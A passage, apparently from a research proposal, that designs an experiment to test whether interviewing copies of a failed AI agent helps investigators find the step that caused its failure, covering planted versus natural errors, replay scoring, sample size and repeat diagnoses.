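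The other half should be natural failures, since tools that do well on planted errors often do badly on natural ones. For these, the experimenters would replay each proposed action and the original action from the same point, as Canale and Soulis do, and score the difference. This score is worth reporting for the planted errors too. When Canale and Soulis ranked 13 models by how often each chose the step most other models chose, the ranking only loosely matched the one based on successful repairs (a correlation of 0.43).

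Suppose the interview finds the right step and ordinary reading misses it in 25% of runs, and the reverse happens in 10%. The experiment would then need about 120 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each group should also have more than one investigator diagnose some of the same runs. When Canale and Soulis asked GPT-6 Luna to diagnose the same failures again, it chose the same step only 74% of the time.

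If both interview groups did better than ordinary readers and equally well as each other, the questions would be useful, but the original agent's answers would add little. If only the group with the original agent did better, its copies would provide something that another model could not. If neither did better, the interview would be a slow way to find an error, though it might still help developers choose a repair. To test that, developers could make the changes each group recommends and count how often the agent fails on similar new tasks.
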